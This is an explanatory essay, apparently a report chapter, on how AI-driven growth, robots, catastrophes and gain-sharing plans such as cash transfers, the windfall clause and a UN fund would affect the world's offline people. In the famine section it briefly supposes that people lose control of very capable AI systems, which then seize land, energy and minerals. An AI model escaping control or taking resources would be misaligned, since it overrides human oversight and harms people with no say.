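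Models of explosive growth go further and predict that each doubling of output could take less time than the one before. Normally, doubling the number of machines without adding workers less than doubles output. An economy that can manufacture its workers escapes this limit, and if some of the new workers do research, they also find better methods. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that a similar loop had sped up growth over thousands of years, because a larger population produced more inventions, which fed a larger population. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Robots could restore it, because a richer economy would build more of them.

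### Energy, materials and permission

An economy cannot double every year for long on Earth if its energy use doubles too. Solar farms supplying all of today's electricity would cover about 300,000 square kilometres. After five doublings they would cover almost 10 million, about the area of China, and after nine they would cover all the land on Earth. Nuclear power, more efficient machines or panels at sea could postpone the limit, but competition for land could already be raising food prices by the fifth doubling.

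The total supply of raw materials limits growth less than the time it takes to start producing them. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the notes to a podcast interview, argues that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier. With abundant labour and energy, miners can dig poorer ores. But input-output tables record purchases, not how long things take to build. For annual doubling, robots would have to open a copper mine in a small fraction of the 17 years it now takes, and before the factories that need the copper exist.

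Forethought argues that annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation, and that competition between countries would make restraint hard to sustain. If one country's output stayed flat for ten years while a rival's doubled every year, the rival's output would grow about a thousandfold. This is a good reason to doubt that every government would hold back, and robot production could take off if just one large country allowed it. But a clinic run by robots in rural Zambia would need permission from Zambia's government, which would not be part of that competition.

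Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, another podcast, discusses doubling times as short as a week and a third stage in which machines build things atom by atom. Nobody has built such machines, so it is hard to say whether they would work at that scale.

### A robot for each of two billion people

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025. The number of times it would have to double to provide one for each of the 2 billion people offline is:

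*Doublings = log₂(2 billion ÷ 5 million) = log₂(400) ≈ 8.6*

The table multiplies this by different doubling times. It also shows how long it would take to supply all of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, in case richer customers come first. The last row uses 2025's growth rate of 9%, which doubles the stock every eight years.

| Time for the number of robots to double | One for each of 2 billion people | One for everyone in the world | Ten for everyone in the world |
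|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| 5 years | 43 years | 53 years | 70 years |
| 8 years, as in 2025 | 70 years | 86 years | 113 years |

If robot production doubled every year, making ten robots for everyone would take only about five years longer than making the first 2 billion, so a long queue of richer customers would add little to poor people's wait. If production doubled every five years, the same queue would add 27 years.

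The fast doubling has not started, and nobody knows when it would. The federation forecasts that yearly installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, about 7% a year. China installed 59% of the new robots in 2025. Most industrial robots are also arms bolted to a factory floor, so they could not weed maize. The calculation treats them as a starting point for general-purpose robots, which do not yet exist in large numbers.

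Energy would not prevent this much smaller expansion. If each robot drew 500 watts for ten hours a day, 2 billion of them would use about 3,650 terawatt-hours a year, or 12% of the world's current electricity supply. A few solar panels could charge a robot in a village with no power line.

### Who would pay for delivery?

Making 2 billion robots would not ensure that any reached a given village. Suppose a robot costs $2,000 and lasts five years, which comes to $400 a year before repairs. A family harvests maize worth $400 a year, and the robot's careful weeding increases the harvest by a quarter, or $100 a year. That is too little for the family to repay a loan for the robot, or for a company to profit from renting it out. The robot adds so little because the family is short of land, water and fertilizer, and already has people to do the weeding. It would be worth buying only if its price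 fell below $500.

Kenya's power company faced the same problem, since few rural families would pay anything close to the cost of a connection. Robots could make it cheaper to string the wire, and at some point families could afford a connection, but until then somebody else would have to pay. Giving away 2 billion robots at $500 each would cost $1 trillion, nearly five times what the main donor countries gave in aid in 2024. If their economies became ten times larger and they gave the same share of income, the robots would cost less than half of one year's aid. An industrial explosion would make this kind of help easier to afford, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone provided it. Equatorial Guinea, for example, has a low vaccination rate despite its oil wealth.

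Goods that need no installer or subsidy would spread more easily. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, more than a third of the capacity of all its power stations. Chinese factories had made panels so cheap that households, farmers and companies bought them without waiting for a government programme. If robots made pumps, bicycles and medicines similarly cheap, traders would take them to any village with a passable road and something to sell. Households with no cash income would still depend on relatives or aid.

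Companies that own robots might also send them to some villages to mine copper under the fields or cover the fields with solar panels, without bringing anything for the residents. Whether the villagers gained would depend on who had the legal right to the land and could enforce it.

### Two Samoas in 1918

A catastrophe caused with AI could reach people who never buy or use AI products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If somebody used AI to make a disease that spread as easily as influenza, people living far from any computer could still catch it, though living far from other people might protect them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 provides a test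 of whether such isolation helps.

On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* landed sick passengers from New Zealand in Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's military rule. Influenza killed between 19% and 22% of the population, the highest recorded death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic, according to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008). American Samoa, roughly 100 kilometres away, recorded no influenza deaths among its about 8,000 people. At Western Samoa's death rate, at least 1,500 of them would have died.

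The islands were about equally remote, but from 23 November the American authorities kept everyone who arrived by ship under observation for five days before letting them ashore. McLeod and colleagues compared death rates across the region.

| Place | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict quarantine | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict quarantine | 0.8 |
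| Mainland Australia | Strict quarantine | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict quarantine, imposed by Australia | Under 10 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial quarantine | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial quarantine | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The table leaves out Tonga because the paper's figure of 840 deaths per 1,000 is almost certainly a misprint. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who looked healthy, so infected people could come ashore before they had symptoms. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, reports that most maritime quarantines elsewhere failed for the same reason or because they began too late.

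Quarantine does not explain all the differences. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet its death rate was far lower than that of the small Pacific island of Nauru. McLeod and colleagues could not separate the effect of quarantine from those of poverty, crowding and earlier immunity. The disease also seems to have been milder by the time it reached the places that had delayed it, such as Tasmania in August 1919 and New Caledonia in 1921.

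Remoteness probably made the epidemic worse once the virus got in. Western Samoa had too few people to nurse the sick. Most families grew their own food, but it ran short because sick adults could not harvest or cook. An Australian military team brought a vaccine in December, about a month after the *Talune* landed, and it may have helped a little. Shanks (2018) explains in *The ‘Influenza’ Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918* that the vaccine contained killed bacteria and no influenza virus, because nobody yet knew that a virus caused the disease.

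Only the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji are known to have escaped the pandemic altogether. By 2009, airlines flew to every Pacific country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* judged timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. This proved too pessimistic during the Covid-19 pandemic. Samoa closed its border in March 2020, and the virus did not spread widely there until March 2022, after most adults had received a vaccine.

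Both escapes depended on a government that could close a harbour or an airport. A village in Malawi has no border it can close, so its people would have to stop going to market and turn away relatives from the city, who might be bringing the money for fertilizer. Faster AI could help by designing a vaccine within days of an outbreak. But the disease would spread by itself, while somebody would have to manufacture the vaccine and bring it to the village.

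### Famine after a distant disaster

A disaster that never touched a village directly could still cut off its food. The best-studied case is a nuclear war that fills the upper atmosphere with soot and cools the planet. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr et al., 2020) combined six crop models with a model of the grain trade to study a limited war between India and Pakistan. In the simulation, the world cools by 1.8°C and harvests of the main crops fall by about 12% in the worst year. The largest losses are in cooler farming regions such as the United States, Europe and China.

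Grain stocks and trade absorb most of the loss in the first year. By the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat is down by 13% worldwide but by more than 20% in 71 countries, home to 1.3 billion people. The difference comes from trade. Suppose exporting countries grow 100 tonnes of grain, eat 70 and sell 30. If the harvest falls to 88 tonnes and they still eat 70, they have only 18 left to sell, 40% less than before. A country that imports half its grain then loses a fifth of its supply, even if its own fields are unharmed.

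Larger disasters would overwhelm these buffers. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a large nuclear war between India and Pakistan, mostly from hunger and mostly outside the two countries. They made the severe assumption that international food trade would stop, but governments readily restrict exports even when harvests are normal, as India did when it banned rice exports in 2007.

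Families that grow their own food would be safer than city dwellers who live on imported wheat, at least where their crops survived the cooling. This is the strongest support that any catastrophe gives the insulation claim. That support would weaken if fertilizer stopped arriving or hungry people came from the towns.

The same models would roughly apply to anything that cut harvests or shipping in the exporting countries, including a cyberattack on ports or a war that AI helped start. They don't cover a world in which people lose control of very capable AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think keeping control is not especially hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, calls that view deeply wrong. If the critic is right and control fails, the systems or their owners might take land, energy and minerals anywhere, and subsistence farmers would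 have no more say over this than programmers.

### Which effects would come sooner

Faster AI progress would speed up AI's effects on people outside the digital economy most where those effects depend on decisions by a few people far away, and least where someone has to visit every household.

| Effect on people offline | Who has to act | With much faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| An export crop loses its market | Chemists, a factory and foreign buyers | Much sooner |
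| Foreign office work disappears, and remittances with it | Employers and their clients | Sooner |
| Energy and metals become dearer | Builders of data centres and robots | Sooner, perhaps until new supply arrives |
| Manufactured goods become cheaper | Factories and traders | Sooner where there is a road and some cash |
| An armed group gets better weapons | One buyer and one supplier | Sooner |
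| A weather warning arrives | An agency with a list of phone numbers | Little change, since it already takes months |
| A new vaccine arrives | Scientists, trial teams and health workers | Faster design, much less change in trials and delivery |
| A home gets electricity or a robot | Somebody who pays for that home | Little change until prices fall very far |

One slow step can account for most of the total time. If a malaria vaccine takes two years to design and eight to test and approve, cutting the design to a week saves only about a fifth of the time. Simulated patients might one day replace some trials, but regulators would first have to compare the simulations with results from real children over several malaria seasons.

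Much faster AI progress would also shorten the warning people get. Indigo planters could read about synthetic dye for 32 years before anyone sold it cheaply. If AI had cut the research to one year and robots had built the factory in two, the planters would have had three years. Those with capital might have managed, since they could switch to sugar or tobacco in a few seasons. On the same timeline, a farmer who planted cocoa in the year that research on a substitute began could lose the market before the trees bore their first full crop.

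## Plans to share the gains and govern the risks

A cocoa farmer who is about to lose her market may need help before AI has made anyone rich enough to pay for it. Several well-known plans for sharing AI's gains would start too late for her, and others would pay for computers and training she would never use. How much a plan would help her depends on which of AI's effects it addresses, how soon it could start, and whether it can reach someone with no phone.

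### Harm before help

In *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) argues that poor countries could feel AI's harms before its benefits. It warns that many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to gain from AI, yet are "already feeling its economic and social disruptions". The title alludes to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. *AI and inequality*, a summary by the civil society network CADE, explains UNDP's view that technological revolutions first widen the gaps between countries, then let some catch up if they can invest and adapt their institutions.

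UNDP attributes the danger partly to poorer countries being less able to use AI. It reports that about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and that fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. Farmers may also have less to gain than office workers. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) puts the productivity gains from AI at 3–5% in finance but less than 1% in agriculture.

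The other part is a vulnerability gap, meaning that poorer countries have less protection against the harms. The evidence that these harms have already arrived is thin. UNDP reports that in one sample, 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's are highly exposed to automation by AI, but an exposed job may never disappear. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen by about 5%, though Schellekens acknowledges that this result relies on American data. The rise in phone prices is better evidence for UNDP's claim, because it has already affected poor people who have never used AI. But the harms need not arrive before the benefits, since AI monsoon forecasts reached Indian farmers within a year.

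UNDP's recommendations are mostly about complements, the other things people need to benefit from a technology. It cites One Laptop per Child, which sent cheap computers to schools without enough trained teachers, local lessons or reliable connections, so many laptops went unused. It recommends that neighbouring countries share computing power and data, and that the least prepared countries start with electricity, devices, cheap payment systems and digital identity. Schellekens adds "simple redress", an easy way to challenge a decision, which might have spared the widow in Telangana years without her rice.

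The timetable is the weakest part of Schellekens's plan, which lists expanding electricity, internet access and devices among the priorities for the first 12 months. A government can start on these in a year, but sub-Saharan Africa would need about 70 years to give everyone electricity, even at the record pace it set in 2025. For someone with no phone, the most promising item is AI that works offline and helps frontline staff. A nurse could carry it on a tablet, so the patient wouldn't need a device.

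### A dollar a day for two billion people

Another approach is to give people money and let them decide what they need. A small payment to everyone who is offline would cost:

*$1 × 365 days × 2 billion people = $730 billion a year*

That is about 0.6% of annual world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. It is about three and a half times what the main donor countries gave in aid in 2024, before the latest cuts, but close to the $690 billion that analysts expected the largest cloud-computing companies to invest in AI in a single year.

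| Source of money | Amount | How long it would pay $1 a day to 2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund for AI, upper figure | $3 billion, once | A day and a half |
| Aid from the main donor countries, 2024 | $212 billion a year | 106 days |
| Largest technology companies' expected AI investment | $690 billion a year | 345 days |

The comparison with investment shows only that the world economy could afford the sum. Companies borrow and spend on data centres because they expect a return, and they would not get one from a gift. If delivering the money cost 10 cents for each dollar paid, that would add $73 billion a year.

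The payments would make a large difference to many recipients. A dollar typically buys two or three times as much in a poor country as in the United States, and a family of five would receive $150 a month. But no sensible programme would pay people for being offline, because some offline people are pensioners in rich countries, many very poor people use the internet, and the rule would give everyone else a reason to avoid it.

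### What cash trials say about a global basic income

Some AI company leaders have suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the answer to lost jobs. GiveDirectly, the charity that helped run Togo's rural payments, has tested the idea in western Kenya. It promised people in some villages a small monthly payment for 12 years. In a second group of villages it made monthly payments for a much shorter period, and in a third it gave people a similar total to the second group's, all at once.

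The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and their colleagues found that the single payment raised people's incomes more than the short series did, mainly because recipients could use it to start or expand a business. People due to receive payments for 12 years invested too. Many joined savings clubs, in which members pool their monthly money and take turns receiving the whole pot. The economists found no sign that recipients became idle.

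Nick Allardice, chief executive of the charity GiveDirectly, favours one large payment over the small, regular ones usually associated with a basic income, because people tend to spend small payments on daily needs. The charity hopes to make a large payment to every person in Malawi at a cost of about $5 billion, or roughly $230 each. By October 2025 it had raised $250 million. Paying the same amount to 2 billion people would have a one-time cost of about $450 billion. Caitlin Tulloch, a research director at GiveDirectly, points out that small, steady payments are still very good at helping people eat and get medical care.

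A single payment is also harder to take away. A family that relies on a monthly transfer from abroad could lose it to a political decision like the American aid cuts of 2025. But a single payment helps most when there is still work or a market to invest in. A family that spent it on cocoa trees just before a cocoa substitute arrived would lose the money as well as the market.

In another Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households, and local prices rose by only about 0.1%. Neighbours who received nothing also became better off, because recipients spent money in local shops. A village can bring in goods from elsewhere, but the whole world can't, so a payment to 2 billion people could raise the price of grain until farmers grew more of it. A payment of a dollar a day would also buy less whenever AI or anything else made food more expensive, unless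 the payment rose with food prices.

### Why a windfall pledge pays nothing at first

Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Their example works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion.

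| Slice of one company's yearly profit | In dollars | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that makes a loss, as OpenAI did in 2025, would owe nothing. A company with a profit of $250 billion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $130 billion. That is $1.3 billion, or 65 cents a year for each person offline. To give each of them a dollar a day, a single company would need a yearly profit of about $4.8 trillion, equal to 4% of world output, and would have to spend its whole donation on people offline.

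The threshold is deliberately high so that shareholders can accept the promise, which will probably never cost them anything. A company that gave away a tenth of its profits today would have less to invest than its rivals. A company whose profits did pass the threshold could easily spare the money.

But the clause would raise much less if several companies shared the profits. If five companies split the $4.8 trillion equally, each would earn $960 billion and stay within the 1% band. Together they would give about $42 billion instead of $730 billion. Competition could also pass most of AI's gains on to customers as lower prices, leaving no windfall.

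People can also lose their livelihoods without any company making extreme profits. The world's whole indigo trade was worth far less than 0.1% of world output, so even if BASF had signed the clause and taken the entire trade, it would have owed Bihar's labourers nothing.

Borrowing can sometimes make future donations available sooner. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how governments pledge money for vaccines over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. In its first five years, the scheme nearly doubled the funds of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Investors buy the bonds because the pledges are fixed and legally binding, and they would have little reason to lend against a windfall that might never come.

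### Owning a share of AI

An ownership stake can be worth money long before profits are extreme, because the owner can sell it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 it dropped the cap, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company's shares. The non-profit can spend that wealth sooner than it could have spent the excess returns, but it has no duty to spend it on people in poor countries.

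Some people would go further and give everyone in the world a small share in AI companies. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and a small number of owners ended up with much of the country's industry. A Malawian farmer who needed cash for a sick child might well sell her share in an AI company she had never heard of.

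A rule against selling would prevent that. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and nobody can sell the right to future payments. But politicians can reduce the payments, and have done so repeatedly since 2016. A worldwide fund would be harder to protect from such cuts, because most of the companies are in the United States, where most of the recipients could not vote.

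Giving people productive assets directly has its own risks. In a trial across six countries, very poor families received livestock, training and some cash, and most were better off years later. The programme failed in one country largely because the chickens died. A plan to distribute robots to villages would likewise depend on choosing suitable ones.

### The UN's fund, panel and dialogue

The UN's main proposal for sharing AI's gains is a Global Fund for AI, which it says would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. The money would go first to countries the UN classes as "AI nascent", which have little computing power, few experts and often no national plan. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of them get basic computing power, data, skills and a strategy, so that they could adapt existing models and test them in clinics or schools.

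It would not pay anyone cash. A person with no phone would gain only if an official or nurse used the new capacity to help her. India's forecasts showed that this can happen, but it adds a step. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN suggested as a model, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. It reaches people who are offline more directly because much of its money buys medicines and bed nets.

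The AI fund has moved slowly. Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he said he would "soon" present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). It was still a proposal on 23 November, when he spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to find the money.

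One idea is for technology companies to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions, and paying everyone offline a dollar a day would require transactions worth about 12 times the world's yearly output. A 2025 summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, far larger than the UN's $3 billion, but the UN cautions that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from.

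The UN has made more progress on discussion and research. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess evidence on AI's benefits and risks. The panel can inform governments that have few experts of their own, but it cannot regulate companies.

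Its companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas on which views were converging. They include the need for sustained investment in poorer countries, but none specifies an amount of money or imposes a binding duty. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

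Two objections come from opposite directions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Without American support, the UN would struggle to bind the companies that matter most. An essay published by Tech Policy Press instead faults the UN for treating AI adoption as a condition of development, which could make poor countries more dependent on foreign technology. That dependence is a danger for a ministry that builds its services on one company's model, but it matters less for a farmer who only needs an accurate forecast to decide when to sow.

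### What could help sooner

Some less ambitious measures could start before AI companies make extreme profits, and they would be useful even if AI mattered less than expected.

| Measure | Effect it acts on | When it could start to help | Someone with no phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain reserves | Sudden rises in food prices | One to three years | Benefits through local markets |
| Cash cards and local pay points | Lost income or dear food | One to three years | Can be paid directly |
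| Public forecasts | Poor harvests | Less than a year where farmers are on a list | Needs radio or a neighbour |
| Cheaper handsets | Lack of access to AI | Months, but memory is scarce | May be able to buy one |
| UN capacity fund | Weak public services | Two to four years after it has money | Benefits only through those services |
| Ownership stakes | Any, depending on spending | When somebody sells shares or they pay dividends | Needs a way to be paid |
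| Windfall clause | Any, depending on spending | After extreme profits | Needs a way to be paid |

A grain reserve lets a government sell food when prices jump. If a person eats 150 kilograms of grain a year, three months' supply for 2 billion people is 75 million tonnes. Buying that much at $250 a tonne would cost about $19 billion, less than 3% of the cost of a year of dollar-a-day payments. Storage would cost extra, and governments would have to buy slowly to avoid driving up prices themselves. They would also have to manage the stocks well. Malawi sold almost all of its reserve shortly before a famine in 2002. A reserve can cover a bad year or two, but it would run out if rich buyers pushed up food prices permanently.

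Cash is more flexible, provided the system for paying it exists before the crisis. Togo's payments went through phones, which most rural women did not own. For Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme, officials instead registered nearly every household in four dry northern counties in advance and opened bank accounts for them. Recipients collect their money from local agents with a card and a fingerprint. When satellite images show vegetation dying, the programme can pay many more households than usual. A government could use the same arrangement with a different trigger, such as the price of maize in local markets or the closure of a large export factory.

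Handset subsidies would work better once the supply of memory chips had grown. While chips are scarce, a subsidy gives poor buyers more to spend but does not create more chips, so part of it would go to memory manufacturers through higher prices.

The later plans depend on some of the earlier ones. If an AI company owed $730 billion in 2040, it could not pay a woman with no phone, bank account or identity document. Registering her and finding a payment agent within walking distance could take years. A government or charity can begin that work without knowing how large the profits will be.

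### Who speaks for people offline?

People who are offline mostly have no part in decisions about AI, and until recently neither did most of their governments. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body's 2024 report, examined seven major international efforts to govern AI and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none, a figure officials still repeat. The Global Dialogue has since brought more governments into the discussion. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

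These governments have gained a platform by attending, and they disagree with one another. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements from September. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed the proposed fund and linked AI to its minerals, including cobalt, which may give it more bargaining power than a speech does.

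A government imperfectly represents its offline citizens. In low-income countries most people are offline, so a politician who needs their votes has a reason to listen to them. But people living under an armed group in eastern Congo have little influence over what ministers in Kinshasa say about minerals. And in Telangana, the families who lost their rice cards had a complaint against the state itself.

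Choosing people by lottery would bring some who never attend conferences into discussions about AI. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change used a lottery to select 100 people from around the world, and local groups provided internet access and interpreters to members who needed them. If a similar 100-person assembly on AI matched the world's population, about 24 members would be offline. They could describe how a failed harvest or a cancelled card affects people, but they would need time to learn about AI, and no government would have to follow their advice.

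There are also limits to what the representatives could control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants small states to be able to shut off a foreign AI model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Such a switch could protect a bank in Bridgetown from a faulty AI agent, but it wouldn't stop a chemist in Germany from using AI to replace a crop, or an American employer from closing a call centre. Only rules in the countries where those people work, or agreements between countries, could affect them.

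### Should they have a say in how fast AI develops?

The case for giving people offline a say in the pace of AI is that they bear some risks they did not choose. A pandemic or war that AI helped cause could kill them, and losing export markets early could ruin them, while most of the early profits would go elsewhere. Guterres argues that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

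Those given a say would not necessarily ask for delay. Nigeria told the General Assembly that it would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and spoke of what AI could do for health care and farming. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Pakistan took calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", because it worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Little is known about what villagers themselves want, partly because many international polls on AI interview people online.

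Delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths among poor people. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If AI led to a vaccine that halved those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Long trials would not reduce this number, since a vaccine that enters trials a year later also comes out a year later. The death toll from delay would be smaller if today's AI could already design the vaccine, or if the main obstacle were a shortage of money for trials and nurses.

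Whether a delay would be worth the lives lost depends on how much it reduced the danger. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 2 billion people. A delay that lost 300,000 lives would, on average, save more than it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.015 percentage points (300,000 ÷ 2 billion). If AI would otherwise have saved 5 million lives a year, the reduction would have to exceed 0.25 points. These thresholds look low, but nobody can measure such small changes in the risk.

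A delay might also fail to reduce the risk, because if only the more careful companies stopped, others could overtake them. Guterres supports stronger safeguards but warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In Barbados he asked governments to develop within a year a shared framework for managing AI's risks, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

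Part of the disagreement would disappear if a slowdown applied only to the most powerful general-purpose models. The AI that improved India's monsoon forecasts and the AlphaFold system that helps vaccine researchers are specialised tools, and governments could let work on them continue. This exemption would save fewer lives if general-purpose models became the main source of new medicines, because the slowdown would then delay those medicines.
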